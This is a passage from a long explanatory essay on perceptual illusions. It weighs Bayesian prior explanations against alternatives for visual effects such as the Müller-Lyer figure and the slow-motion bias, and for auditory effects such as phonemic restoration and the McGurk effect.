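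Recordings alone cannot show whether cells that respond to an illusory contour also help to produce it. In 2025, Hyeyoung Shin, Hillel Adesnik and colleagues tested this in mice. They identified a small group of V1 cells that responded to illusory contours but not to the separate shapes that produce them. They then activated those cells with precisely aimed light while the mice were looking at no figure. The rest of the V1 network produced the activity pattern that normally accompanies an illusory contour.

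This is good evidence that connections within V1 can complete a pattern from a few cells. An assumption such as "aligned edges belong together" could therefore lie in the strength of connections rather than in a stored rule. The experiment did not test whether the mice saw an edge when the researchers activated the cells.

### Explanations that need no prior

Some illusions may be by-products of early visual processing. Many cells in the retina respond to light at the centre of a small region but are inhibited by light around it. This *lateral inhibition* exaggerates differences at edges. It explains why a grey patch looks lighter on black than on white, even if the visual system assumes nothing about shadows or lighting. It probably also contributes to the checker shadow illusion, where darker squares surround the light square.

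Simple lateral inhibition cannot account for White's illusion, in which grey bars replace parts of the black and white stripes in a grating. The bars on the black stripes look lighter than those on the white stripes, although most of their border touches white. But Barbara Blakeslee and Mark McCourt reproduced the illusion in 1999 with a set of filters of different sizes and orientations, so the failure of simple lateral inhibition does not by itself show that the visual system is making an inference.

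A better test is to change what the scene implies while keeping the local contrasts the same. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, did this by showing people two copies of a drawn surface, one upside down. One copy seemed to face upwards and the other downwards, and people more often chose the upward-facing one as darker. If light comes from above, an upward-facing surface receives more of it, so it must be made of darker material to send the same amount to the eye. A filter that only compares each point with its surroundings should produce the same output for both copies.

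Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, offer a more serious alternative to the slow-motion prior. They trained a small neural network to recognise the speed and direction of moving photographs. Every speed appeared equally often, so nothing in the training indicated that slow motion is common. The network still estimated lower speeds for low-contrast patterns, as people do. In natural images, neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, so a slow movement changes the picture less than a fast one does. The network had learned to associate low contrast over space and time with low speed. When the researchers reversed that relationship in the training images, the network estimated higher speeds for low-contrast patterns. Networks trained on mostly slow or mostly fast movement both showed the usual illusion.

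The researchers then tested the two explanations on eight people. If a slow prior causes the illusion, anything that makes speed harder to judge should make a pattern look slower. They made speed harder to judge by varying the pattern's speed while keeping its contrast the same. People's answers became even less consistent than with low contrast, but the pattern did not look significantly slower.

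With eight people, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the slow prior predicts a larger effect in this condition than with low contrast, and the results clearly showed the opposite. However, there is also evidence for some kind of slow prior beyond the effects of contrast. *Hierarchical motion perception as causal inference*, which deals with how people see motion inside larger moving structures, fitted a prior to each observer's reports and found that each prior had most of its weight at zero speed. Rideaux and Welchman accept that their result can be described in Bayesian terms. On their account, the visual system has learned how speed is related to contrast, and earlier models used the wrong assumption.

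### When perception moves away from the prior

In the Gaussian model, errors are always towards what is common, but some real errors are in the other direction. For example, vertical and horizontal edges are especially common in natural scenes, yet a line tilted slightly away from vertical often looks more tilted than it is.

Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained this in 2015 with *efficient coding*, the idea that a nervous system with limited capacity should represent common things most precisely. The visual system distinguishes small differences in tilt better near vertical than further away. When it registers a slight tilt, the range of true tilts that could have produced the signal therefore extends further on the side away from vertical. This lopsided likelihood can shift the estimate away from vertical by more than the prior shifts it towards vertical.

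The theory also predicts that noise inside the nervous system pushes the estimate away from the common value, while noise in the picture itself pulls it back towards that value. Wei and Stocker found both patterns in published data. Perception is therefore not always biased towards the prior, and a researcher who sees an error away from the common value cannot conclude that perception isn't Bayesian.

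An advantage of efficient coding is that it leaves less room to adjust the prior, which has to fit both the errors people make and how finely they can discriminate speeds. If precision is proportional to how common a speed is, the smallest difference in speed that people can detect should be proportional to 1/p(v). For example, if 8°/s is half as common as 4°/s, people should need twice as large a difference to notice a change at 8°/s. A prior proportional to 1/v therefore predicts Weber's law, the finding that the smallest noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the starting value.

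### The "just-so story" objection

In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis accused Bayesian psychologists of telling "just-so stories". They argued that researchers often choose the prior and the likelihood after seeing the data, and that a Bayesian model with enough freedom can fit almost anything. They also complained that researchers seldom compare these models with good non-Bayesian ones.

Some experiments suggest that faint patterns look *faster* at high speeds, although the finding is disputed. Stocker and Simoncelli did not see this effect in their own data, but noted that their model could accommodate it with a prior that rises again at high speeds. If a prior can rise or fall to suit the results, a good fit is only weak evidence that the visual system makes that assumption.

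Researchers must also choose a rule for turning the posterior into a percept. Suppose the prior falls as 1/v, the code is efficient, and the noise is 0.3 on a logarithmic scale of speed. For a measurement of 10°/s, the posterior peaks at about 9.1°/s, but its average is about 10.5°/s. Noise therefore makes the pattern look slower if people see the peak and faster if they see the average. Stocker and Simoncelli use the peak, whereas Adams and colleagues, in their work on shading, assume that observers choose each shape with a frequency equal to its probability. Either choice may be reasonable, but researchers need a reason for it besides its fit to the data.

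Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same year that Bayesian inference is a framework for building theories, so one experiment can't refute it, but particular models with particular priors can fail. They also denied that most Bayesian researchers think people are optimal in everything they do. The reply is fair, since better data did show that the bell-shaped prior in the 2002 model of speed was wrong. But it also means that a model gives the framework little support if someone chose its prior to fit the illusion it explains, and that support has to come from predictions that the illusion did not already determine.

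One kind of prediction is about the prior itself, which researchers can try to measure without using the illusion. Salisbury, Palmer and Rieke (2025) tracked points in films of natural scenes in *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes* and found that very fast movements are more common than a bell curve would predict. The priors that Stocker and Simoncelli inferred from people's choices had the same feature. The match is only partial evidence, because movement at the eye also depends on how people move their eyes, heads and bodies.

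In *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons*, Zhang and Stocker used recordings of 480 cells in monkeys' area MT, a part of the brain that represents movement, to calculate how precisely the cells encode each speed. If the code is efficient, a prior can be inferred from this precision. The inferred prior predicted people's choices in the 2006 experiment as well as a prior fitted to the choices themselves. This is the best quantitative support for the slow-motion prior, although it compares monkeys' cells with people's judgements and assumes efficient coding. It also doesn't answer Rideaux and Welchman, because the human data it explains come from patterns that differ in contrast.

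A real assumption should also affect more than one task, and the results for the assumption that light comes from above are mixed. People who learned a new light direction by touching shaded discs also changed their judgements of how light or dark a surface was (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004; *Re-learning the light source prior*). But *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* found that such training changed people's judgements of shape without changing how they searched for a shaded object among others.

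Kobayashi and colleagues estimated each person's assumed light direction once from judgements of shape and once from judgements of lightness. For Japanese participants, the average was 22 degrees left of overhead for shape and about 1 degree left for lightness. A European group gave a similar result. Among the Japanese participants, a person's direction in one task barely predicted their direction in the other, with a correlation of 0.05. An earlier study by Wendy Adams found positive correlations between tasks, but her participants judged whether differences in brightness came from paint or lighting, not which surface looked darker. The visual system may have several assumptions about light for different purposes, but a theory that adds a new assumption whenever one fails to carry over between tasks can't predict when an assumption will carry over.

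Researchers can also vary the noise and see whether the illusion changes as predicted. Rideaux and Welchman's experiment is one such test. Another involves the Aubert–Fleischl effect, in which a moving object is supposed to look slower when people follow it with their eyes. One Bayesian model attributes this to less precise signals during eye movements, which would give the slow-motion prior more influence. *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect*, with 50 participants, did not find the large difference its researchers expected. So far, the slow-motion prior has predicted the form of people's errors better than it has predicted what happens when their signals get worse for reasons other than low contrast.

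Predictions about timing are harder to add to an explanation once the results are known. In *Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference*, Biswas, Vacher and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide natural images into objects. They reasoned that if the visual system assumes objects are compact and divides an image in repeated steps, it should finish sooner when the image fits that assumption. The timing of people's choices followed this pattern and reflected each person's own spatial biases.

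### What "inference" means here

The claim that perception is an inference means that what people see depends on both the signal and regularities of the world, roughly as Bayes' rule would combine them. The brain could do this without calculating probabilities. Rideaux and Welchman's network, for example, produced biased outputs because of fixed offsets in its units, and it had no separate stage for applying a prior.

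A percept can be optimal without being accurate or resting on good assumptions. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* explains that percepts in Bayesian models are optimal in the sense that they make the best use of a given prior and likelihood, which need not themselves be optimal. The paper also treats a good fit to behaviour as evidence of optimisation, but this gives the fit too much weight when researchers have chosen the prior to produce it.

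Making inferences in this sense also gives people no special knowledge of their own assumptions. Murray and Adams describe an experiment in which people judged the shape of a bumpy surface lit from directions that varied from place to place. When judging shape, people allowed for large changes in lighting that they could not detect when asked directly. In another study, people's estimates of the lighting in a scene differed substantially from the estimates that would explain how light or dark its surfaces looked to them. An experimenter will therefore learn more about what someone's visual system assumes about light from how they see shaded discs than from asking them where the light is.

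## How to test whether those assumptions are inborn, learned or open to belief

An assumption that produces an illusion could be inborn, learned from what people see, or dependent on what they believe at the time. If it is inborn, people should make the error the first time they see the figure, wherever they grew up. If it is learned, the error should be weaker or absent in people without the relevant experience. If it depends on belief, the error should shrink when people find out the truth about the figure.

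Some assumptions are at least partly learned, since touching shaded discs can retrain people's assumption that light comes from above. Psychologists have tried all of these tests on the Müller-Lyer figure, in which a line with outward fins looks longer than an equal line with inward fins.

### Corners, averages and blur

How the illusion works determines what there is to learn. In 1963, Richard Gregory proposed that the visual system reads the fins as corners seen in depth. In the far corner of a room, the edges of the floor and ceiling spread away from the ends of the upright edge, like outward fins. At the near corner of a building, the edges of the roof and the ground run back from the upright edge, like inward fins. An object's size is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it fills at the eye. If two lines fill the same angle, but the visual system treats the one with outward fins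 as 10 per cent further away, that line should look 10 per cent longer.

Other theories don't involve depth. One is that people cannot fully separate the line from the rest of the figure, so the length they perceive is a weighted average of the line's length and the distance between the fin tips. Suppose a 100 mm line has 20 mm fins at 45 degrees. The tips are then about 128 mm apart if the fins point outward and 72 mm apart if they point inward. If the line's length had a weight of 80 per cent and the distance between the tips 20 per cent, the two lines would look about 106 and 94 mm long. Another theory is that the fins make people misjudge where the line ends, perhaps because early vision blurs fine detail and merges the fins with the ends of the line.

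*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) reports that many of these theories have had at least partial success, and that researchers increasingly think several mechanisms are at work. These all push perceived length in the same direction, so we can't tell from the size of the illusion how much each contributes. An experiment can therefore rule out Gregory's corners as the whole explanation without showing that they play no part. And if averaging or blur produces most of the illusion, people may not need to learn anything about corners to see it.

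### The carpentered world

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues published the best-known evidence that people need to learn to see the Müller-Lyer illusion. They tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, mostly in Africa but also in the Philippines and the United States. Each person saw 12 versions of the figure with different line lengths and said which line was longer. The researchers counted how many answers fitted the illusion. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, showed a large effect, many other groups showed a smaller one, and the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, showed almost none.

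Segall and his colleagues suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read such angles as corners, an idea that became known as the *carpentered world* hypothesis. Gregory supported his own theory with these results and with the case of a man who had been blind since infancy, regained his sight about fifty years later and hardly saw the illusions.

The results became famous again in 2010, when Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued that psychology relies too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The Müller-Lyer illusion was their leading example. They called it "a kind of culturally evolved by-product" and suggested that it might not exist for people raised in other surroundings.

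This is a stronger claim than saying that surroundings make the illusion larger or smaller. Amir and Firestone mainly argue against the strong version, that people would not see the illusion at all without experience that most humans in history never had.

### Fish, fingers and newly sighted children

In a 2020 experiment by Maria Santacà and Christian Agrillo, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish then saw two equal lines with fins, they chose the one with outward fins, as the Müller-Lyer illusion predicts. Control tests ruled out a preference for the larger figure. The guppies had grown up among gravel and plants in a tank with transparent walls. They could have seen its corners only from the inside, yet they also made the expected error when one line was plain and the other had inward fins. Pigeons, parakeets, horses and capuchin monkeys show the illusion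 too. A study of British pet dogs did not find it, although the dogs had presumably lived among carpentry all their lives.

In 2005, Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in photographs of grass, trees and slopes, then searched the photographs for places that matched the lines and fins of the figure. Where the fins pointed outwards, the physical source of the line was more likely to be long. Scenes with buildings showed this pattern no more strongly than scenes without them. This is good evidence against the idea that carpentered surroundings are specially responsible for the illusion, but it doesn't show that the illusion is inborn. A child could learn the pattern from natural scenes, or evolution could have built it into the visual system. Amir and Firestone do not themselves claim that the pattern causes the illusion.

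The illusion also persists when semicircles replace the fins, and even when the whole figure consists of nine dots. It affects the apparent distance between two faces too, depending on whether they look towards or away from each other. Gregory's corner explanation does not easily account for these versions, though corners could still contribute to the illusion in the original figure.

Theories that people learn the Müller-Lyer illusion from rooms have even more trouble explaining why it also occurs by touch. In 1992, Suzuki and Arashida had blindfolded people trace raised versions of the figure with a finger. The line with inward fins had to be 30 per cent longer than the other to feel equal to it, compared with 28 per cent when people judged by sight. A room's corner casts an arrow-shaped image on the retina but not on a fingertip, so people have no reason to learn from rooms that raised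 fins mean depth. People who have been blind from birth feel the illusion at least as strongly as blindfolded sighted people do. Averaging fits these results much better, because people could mix up a line with its fins by touch just as they could by sight.

The most direct test would be to show the figure to someone who has never seen anything. Newborn babies can't say which line looks longer, and by the time children can, they have had years of practice at seeing. Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues avoided this problem in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset* (2015) with the help of Project Prakash, which offers free cataract surgery to blind children in India. They tested nine children aged 8 to 16 born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Before surgery, the children could see no more than hand movements close to their faces, according to Scientific American's *Illusions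 in the Formerly Blind*.

Surgeons replaced the lens in one of each child's eyes and patched that eye for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, the researchers showed the children several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure and asked whether the lines were the same length and, if not, which was longer. All nine children chose the line with outward fins in every version. If each had picked one of the two lines at random, there would have been a 1 in 512 chance of all nine choosing that line on any given version. The children also saw the Ponzo illusion, in which the upper of two equal bars looks longer when it lies between converging lines.

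Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and nobody knew how much the children had seen earlier in their lives. The small sample matters little, because every child gave the same answer. The crude measure is a bigger problem, because it shows that the children had the illusion but not how strong it was. As for early sight, parents had noticed the children's blindness within their first months, and doctors' examinations were consistent with cataracts from birth. The children may have seen some light and movement, but far less than the San see every day.

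The children's illusion may not have worked in the same way as other people's, because their vision was still poor after surgery and blur alone may be enough to produce the effect. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* gives some reason to suspect this. It reports that children with impaired sight from birth had a stronger illusion than children with healthy sight, and that the illusion was weaker in older children and in those who had used magnifiers or other aids. The paper's interpretation is that visual experience matters. If so, experience seems to reduce the illusion, which would also fit the finding that sighted children show a stronger illusion than adults. The carpentered world hypothesis, however, requires experience to create the illusion.

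### What the old data contain

None of this explains why Segall's groups differed so much. Amir and Firestone reexamined the original reports and found that carpentry explained the results poorly. The three groups with the weakest illusion were the San, the Bété of Ivory Coast and labourers at a South African gold mine, but the Bété lived in rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows. Of all the non-Western groups, only the San and the Zulu lived mainly in round houses, and the Zulu had a slightly stronger illusion than average. Segall's team had not measured carpentry either, but relied on a questionnaire about the surroundings that one person at each site had filled in.

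Segall's team also excluded many participants, in some groups more than half. It excluded some because they chose the line with outward fins every time, which the team took as a sign of confusion. But a person with a very strong illusion would give the same answers, so excluding such people could make a group's illusion look weaker than it was. With everyone included, the Zulu were closer to the Western groups. The team also reported that some interpreters might not have conveyed the question properly, and that one tester had felt an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

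Other studies found patterns that do not fit the carpentry explanation. In 1905, W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urali and Sholaga people, who lived in the jungle in India, experienced the illusion more strongly than English participants. In a 1970 study, rural Xhosa people in South Africa experienced it more strongly than urban Xhosa people.

These problems make Segall's data poor evidence for the effect of carpentry, but they do not show that everyone has the same illusion. Bad translation and biased exclusions can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Someone would have to repeat the study with better methods to find out whether people differ.

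### Circles and rectangles in Namibia

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, used other illusions to argue that culture affects perception. They compared city-dwellers in the UK and US with people in a growing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, and found "profound differences". One of the illusions was the café wall, in which staggered rows of black and white tiles make parallel lines look tilted. A fuller account, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, reports that rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to the UK and US participants, and vice versa.

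The most striking result came from the coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern that many people see as rows of sunken rectangular panels but that also contains circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 per cent of the UK and US participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba people from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. blue News (2025) adds that 81 per cent of the UK and US participants saw only rectangles, while among the villagers 48 per cent saw only circles and fewer than 2 per cent saw only rectangles. About half of the villagers therefore saw both shapes, compared with fewer than a fifth of the UK and US participants.

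The coffer picture contains both shapes, so neither group was wrong. People may differ in which parts they attend to or group together even if their visual systems judge the length of every line identically. The café wall is a better challenge to Amir and Firestone because its lines are parallel whether or not a viewer sees them that way. If villagers see them as parallel, something in their experience, or in how they approach the picture, removes an error that others make.

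Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* cautions that it would take more research to show that buildings, such as the round huts in which many Himba people live, explain the coffer result. Villages and cities also differ in schooling, screens and printed pictures, and the Namibian town differs from the villages in several of these ways.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it than when small ones do. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment* describes tests of 336 people in which UK children showed a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8, while traditional Himba children showed none until they were 9 or 10. Children in the nearest town showed more of it than those in the villages. Experience therefore seems to affect at least the illusion's strength and when it appears. In *Testing geometry and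 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, two children who had been treated for cataracts in both eyes were more susceptible to illusions of length, including the Müller-Lyer, than to the Ebbinghaus and another illusion of size. Two children are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that the two kinds of illusion may depend on experience to different degrees.

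Linnell et al. report that more and less urbanised people also differ in how light or dark surfaces look to them. The Müller-Lyer illusion is therefore a poor guide to illusions in general, because there is strong evidence that people can see it without much visual experience, while experience seems to substantially affect several other illusions.

### Why knowing the answer doesn't help

Vision could learn from years of seeing and still be unaffected by what a person believes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1980s that vision is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that it draws on a limited store of information and has no access to what else a person knows or wants. His main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even after people measure the lines and learn that they are equal. If vision could use that knowledge, it should correct the error. Zenon Pylyshyn used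 the same example to argue that vision is *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that beliefs cannot influence it.

Bayes' rule gives the argument some support. Someone who has just used a ruler might reasonably put the odds that the lines are equal at a million to one. If the visual system started from those odds, the lines would look unequal only if the fins provided evidence stronger than a million to one for a difference in length. The visual system's prior is much more likely to be separate from what the person believes.

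Fodor argued that encapsulated vision gives scientists with rival theories common ground. If their theories changed what they saw, they might never agree on an observation. Robert McCauley and Henrich replied in 2006 that this common ground was doubtful if people in some cultures did not see the illusion. But Fodor's view allows experience to shape vision slowly over a lifetime, which philosophers call *diachronic* penetration. It rules out *synchronic* penetration, in which a belief changes what a person sees at the time. Even if the carpentered world hypothesis were true, people still couldn't make the lines look equal by learning that they are.

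The argument from persistence shows only that one belief fails to remove one illusion, but Fodor wanted a conclusion about vision as a whole. A belief could also weaken an illusion too slightly for anyone to notice, for example from 12 per cent to 11 per cent. To test Fodor's conclusion, researchers have to look for cases in which belief does change what people see.

### Claims that belief changes what people see

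Psychologists have reported many such cases. In 1947, Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman found that children overestimated the size of coins compared with cardboard discs, and that poor children overestimated more than rich ones. In 2006, Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji reported that people judge a Black face to be darker than a white face of the same average brightness. They attributed this to expectations about race.

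Firestone and Scholl argue that none of the evidence they reviewed establishes that beliefs or desires change perception. In some studies, as with the heavy ball and the backpack, people were reporting a judgement or giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. In others, the pictures differed in ways that have nothing to do with belief. Levin and Banaji's photographs of faces had the same average brightness, but the light and dark areas were arranged differently. When Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces until many viewers no longer saw any difference in race, those viewers still judged the same face to be darker.

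Effects of memory can also be mistaken for effects on perception. One team found that people recognised briefly flashed words more easily if the words were about morality, and concluded that moral words "pop out" in vision. Firestone and Scholl got the same result with words for clothing, which nobody thinks the visual system favours. Memory can explain both results, because related words prime one another, so that reading "pyjamas" makes "slippers" easier to recognise.

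They also set aside most effects of attention. Someone who looks at one part of a picture because of a belief will see that part better, but only because the input to their vision has changed, as it would if they turned on a light. This is the most disputable part of the critique. If attention can change how an object looks while the eyes stay still, that is not obviously just a change of input. Still, anyone who claims that belief changes perception needs to show more than that people notice what they are looking for.

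A reading experiment can separate learning from belief. If striped patches replace the middle letters of a word, as in "w##t", people who view it from far enough away often see real letters there. Only people who know the script could have this illusion, so it must be learned. Firestone then put such words in a sentence whose meaning should have made them clear: "She w##t to the doctor for a w##t on her foot." If vision used the meaning of the sentence, readers should have seen "went" and then "wart". Amir and Firestone write that readers instead sheepishly reported seeing "She west to the doctor for a west on her foot". What they saw therefore depended on years of reading but not on their understanding of the sentence.

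Beliefs may still influence vision in cases other than this one. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey tend to make it slightly blue, as though a truly grey banana looked a little yellow to them. But this too could come from an association that vision has built up over years of seeing yellow bananas, rather than from what the person believes about the picture.

When people learn that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal, they can correct what they report about the lengths, but the lines still look unequal to them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended learning to recognise the figure and to mistrust one's impression of length whenever fins are present. That prevents the mistaken judgement but doesn't change the impression.

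It also shows that people can report how an object looks without just restating what they believe about it, since here the report and the belief differ. But most people who know that the lines are equal also know that the top one is supposed to look longer, and they could be repeating that. Reports from people who have never heard of the illusion are therefore especially useful, and children who had been able to see for only a few hours were among the least likely to know about it.

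## What illusions of hearing show

People seldom discover that they have heard something that wasn't there, because a sound is over before they can check it, whereas they can look again at a line and measure it. Experimenters can detect these mistakes because they know exactly what is on the recording.

### Missing sounds that people hear

In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, Warren (1970) replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough of the same length. Of the 20 students who heard it, 19 said no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. Colleagues who knew about the edit still heard the "s" as distinctly as the sounds that were there. This effect is called *phonemic restoration*, after the phoneme, a unit of speech such as "s" or "k".

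When a cough replaced the "s" in a word, none of the students could say where the cough fell, and half of them placed it outside the word. But when silence replaced the "s", listeners noticed the gap and knew where it was.

Warren and Obusek, in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, repeated the experiment with 180 students. They told one group of 20 that a cough had replaced part of the sentence, but nobody in the group located the cough. Across the seven groups that heard a cough, tone or buzz instead of speech, only one of 560 answers was right about both where the noise was and whether it had replaced anything. When a silent gap replaced the speech, 24 of 80 answers were right.

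The two mistakes differ as evidence about introspection. Warren and Obusek note that listeners don't believe they can place the cough accurately, and guess when they have to answer. But they don't doubt that they heard the "s", and "I heard an s" may be a true claim about how the speech sounded to them even though no "s" reached their ears.

A listener might also call the sentence complete merely because they understood it. Arthur Samuel tested this in 1981 using some recordings in which noise replaced a speech sound and others in which noise was added to the intact sound. Listeners were worse at telling the two kinds apart in real words than in invented ones, so knowing a word seems to make the restored sound more like a real one. A sentence that made the word predictable mainly made listeners more willing to say that nothing was missing.

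Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, looked for brain activity corresponding to the restored sound in five patients who had electrodes on the cortex to locate the source of their seizures. The patients heard pairs of words such as "faster" and "factor", and versions in which noise replaced the one sound that differs. They heard the same noisy recording as "faster" on some trials and "factor" on others. In auditory cortex, the response to the noise resembled the response to whichever word the patient reported, most strongly about 150 milliseconds after the missing sound should have begun. When the researchers reconstructed the sound's frequencies from the brain activity, the high hiss of an "s" appeared only on trials where the patient heard "faster".

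The researchers had developed this reconstruction method while the patients listened to ordinary speech, so it did not depend on the choice between two words. This makes it hard to explain restoration as a decision made after hearing the noise, although only four word pairs produced both percepts. Activity in the left frontal cortex also predicted which word a patient would report, before the missing sound was due. In about 76 per cent of cases, patients who heard single words reported whichever of the two they had heard last. Someone who explained "I heard 'faster' because that is what the voice said" would be wrong about how they came to hear the word.

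Restoration also happens with sounds other than speech. A tone with gaps in it sounds continuous if noise fills the gaps, and *Noises on*, a review of how brains deal with noise, reports that cells in the auditory cortex of cats and monkeys respond to this combination as they do to an unbroken tone. The noise has to be able to hide the tone. In *Illusory sound texture reveals multi-second statistical completion in auditory scene analysis*, silences of a fifth of a second between the sound and the noise eliminated the illusion. That makes sense if the auditory system is working out what probably happened, since a sound that stops before the noise begins has really stopped. Not everyone hears the illusion. In *Individual Differences in Sound-in-Noise Perception Are Related to the Strength of Short-Latency Neural Responses to Noise*, 13 per cent of the 46 participants never reported it consistently.

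### Whistles that turn into words

Sine-wave speech replaces a voice with three or four pure tones. *Sinewave Synthesis*, a web page by one of the method's developers, explains that the tones follow the changing resonances of the speaker's vocal tract and that the method discards everything else. Listeners in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981) could still identify what the speaker had said from three tones.

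Sine-wave speech sounds like several whistles at once to people who don't recognise it as speech. Remez, Pardo and colleagues, in *On the Bistability of Sine Wave Analogues of Speech*, say that few listeners notice any speech in it unless someone asks them to transcribe it. That may be too strong, because in *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech*, between 36 and 71 per cent of the people in three groups called it speech before any training, and more than 93 per cent did afterwards.

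Unlike the experience of the Müller-Lyer lines, this experience can change when the listener is given information. It is less clear that a belief causes the change. People who are told that the whistles are speech also learn what to listen for, and Firestone and Scholl do not count such attention effects as cases of belief changing perception. Training often includes hearing the original sentence, which gives the listener a specific pattern to match.

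People still hear the whistles once they hear the words. Remez and colleagues asked 19 listeners to decide whether a particular whistle was part of a sine-wave word and whether the word matched a printed one. The listeners did well at both. With ordinary synthetic speech, listeners were close to chance at picking out a comparable component (d′ near zero), because the components had fused into a voice. Reports of hearing whistles and of hearing a word can therefore both be accurate descriptions of the same sound.

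Reports of hearing speech need to be checked against other measures. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation of top-down expectations for speech* describes an earlier study in which people who often hear voices said they had recognised sine-wave speech sooner than others did, but did no better on a later discrimination test. The paper's replication added a more objective measure because the earlier study had relied on self-report. A similar doubt applies to *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity*, which found that people report a new voice when a line of dialogue would make more sense coming from someone else, even though the speaker hasn't changed. They may hear a different voice, as the paper concludes, or they may infer that the speaker has changed.

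In May 2018, a short recording became famous because some people heard it as "laurel" and others as "yanny". It came from an online dictionary's entry for "laurel", but someone had played it through loudspeakers and recorded it again, which exaggerated the higher frequencies. Those frequencies suggest "yanny" and the lower ones suggest "laurel", so turning one range up or down can switch what a person hears. Small loudspeakers with little bass make "yanny" more likely, and hearing loss at high frequencies makes "laurel" more likely. People listening to the same loudspeaker also disagreed, presumably because their ears differed or because they gave each range a different weight. Those who insisted the voice said "yanny" were wrong about the word spoken, but they were probably right about how it sounded to them.

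### Pitch that rises without getting higher

Roger Shepard published an illusion of endlessly rising pitch in 1964. Each of his tones combines pure tones an octave apart, for example at 110, 220, 440 and 880 Hz, continuing in both directions. The middle ones are loud, and the highest and lowest are too faint to notice. If every component goes up by a semitone, or about 6 per cent, the tone sounds higher. After twelve such steps, each component has doubled in frequency, so the 110 Hz component is now at 220 Hz and the 220 Hz one is at 440 Hz. Because the loudness at each frequency has stayed the same, this is the tone the sequence began with.

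The listener hears twelve steps up and ends on the tone they started with. Each report that "this one is higher than the last" correctly describes how that step sounds, but together the reports imply that the tone is higher than itself. Appearances can be inconsistent with one another even when people report each of them correctly.

Semitone steps sound like rises because each component is followed by one just above it, while the nearest one below is eleven semitones away. Diana Deutsch removed that clue in 1986 by using steps of six semitones, or tritones. A component at 311 Hz is six semitones above 220 and six below 440, so the step is equally consistent with a rise and a fall. Listeners still hear one or the other. In this *tritone paradox*, two people can disagree about the same pair of tones, and one person may hear some pairs rise and others fall, depending on the starting note.

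Deutsch found different patterns among people from California and the south of England, and argued that the difference came from the pitch range of the speech they had grown up with. In 2017, Claire Chambers and colleagues showed that brief tones played just before an ambiguous pair could also push listeners strongly towards hearing the pair rise or fall.

### Lips that change a syllable and beeps that add a flash

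In 1976, Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice saying "ba" onto a film of lips saying "ga". Nearly all the adults they tested heard "da", which neither the voice nor the lips had produced. People who experience the effect hear "ba" when they close their eyes. This shows them that seeing the lips changed what they heard, which they couldn't have told from the sound of the "da" alone.

Later studies found the effect to be much less uniform. *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers* tested 307 people with nine video clips. They reported the fused syllable on 48 per cent of trials in China and 44 per cent in the United States, but individuals in both countries ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The weakest clip produced the effect on 14 per cent of trials and the strongest on 83 per cent. *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception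 of the McGurk effect in native Japanese speakers* tested 80 people with a different set of 15 clips. They averaged only 23 per cent, and the averages for individual clips ranged from 3 to 78 per cent. Because the two studies used different clips, the lower average does not show that Japanese speakers rely less on lip movements.

Researchers often use the McGurk effect to measure how strongly a person combines sight and sound, but several findings make that use doubtful. *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?* notes that people report more fusions when they choose from a list than when they can give any answer. In *The unity hypothesis revisited*, which paired male voices with female faces and the reverse, 34 people reported fewer fusions in a later block of trials, 12 reported more and 43 didn't change. Kristin Van Engen and colleagues found in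 2017 that people's susceptibility did not predict how well they understood sentences in noise when they could see the speaker. The illusion is good evidence that seeing a speaker's lips can change what people hear, but one person's score is weak evidence of how they follow a conversation.

Sound can also change what people see. In 2000, Ladan Shams and colleagues paired a single brief flash with two beeps about a twentieth of a second apart, and people often reported two flashes. This is the *sound-induced flash illusion*. It fits a more general tendency for sound to dominate sight in judgements of timing, which Burr, Banks and Morrone (2009) confirmed in *Auditory dominance over vision in the perception of interval duration*. They point out that hearing is better than vision at locating events in time, though vision is usually better at locating them in space.

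### Where a voice seems to come from

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet, even to people who know the puppet can't speak. The classic explanation is that vision "captures" sound. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, tested the idea that the brain instead gives more weight to whichever signal is more reliable.

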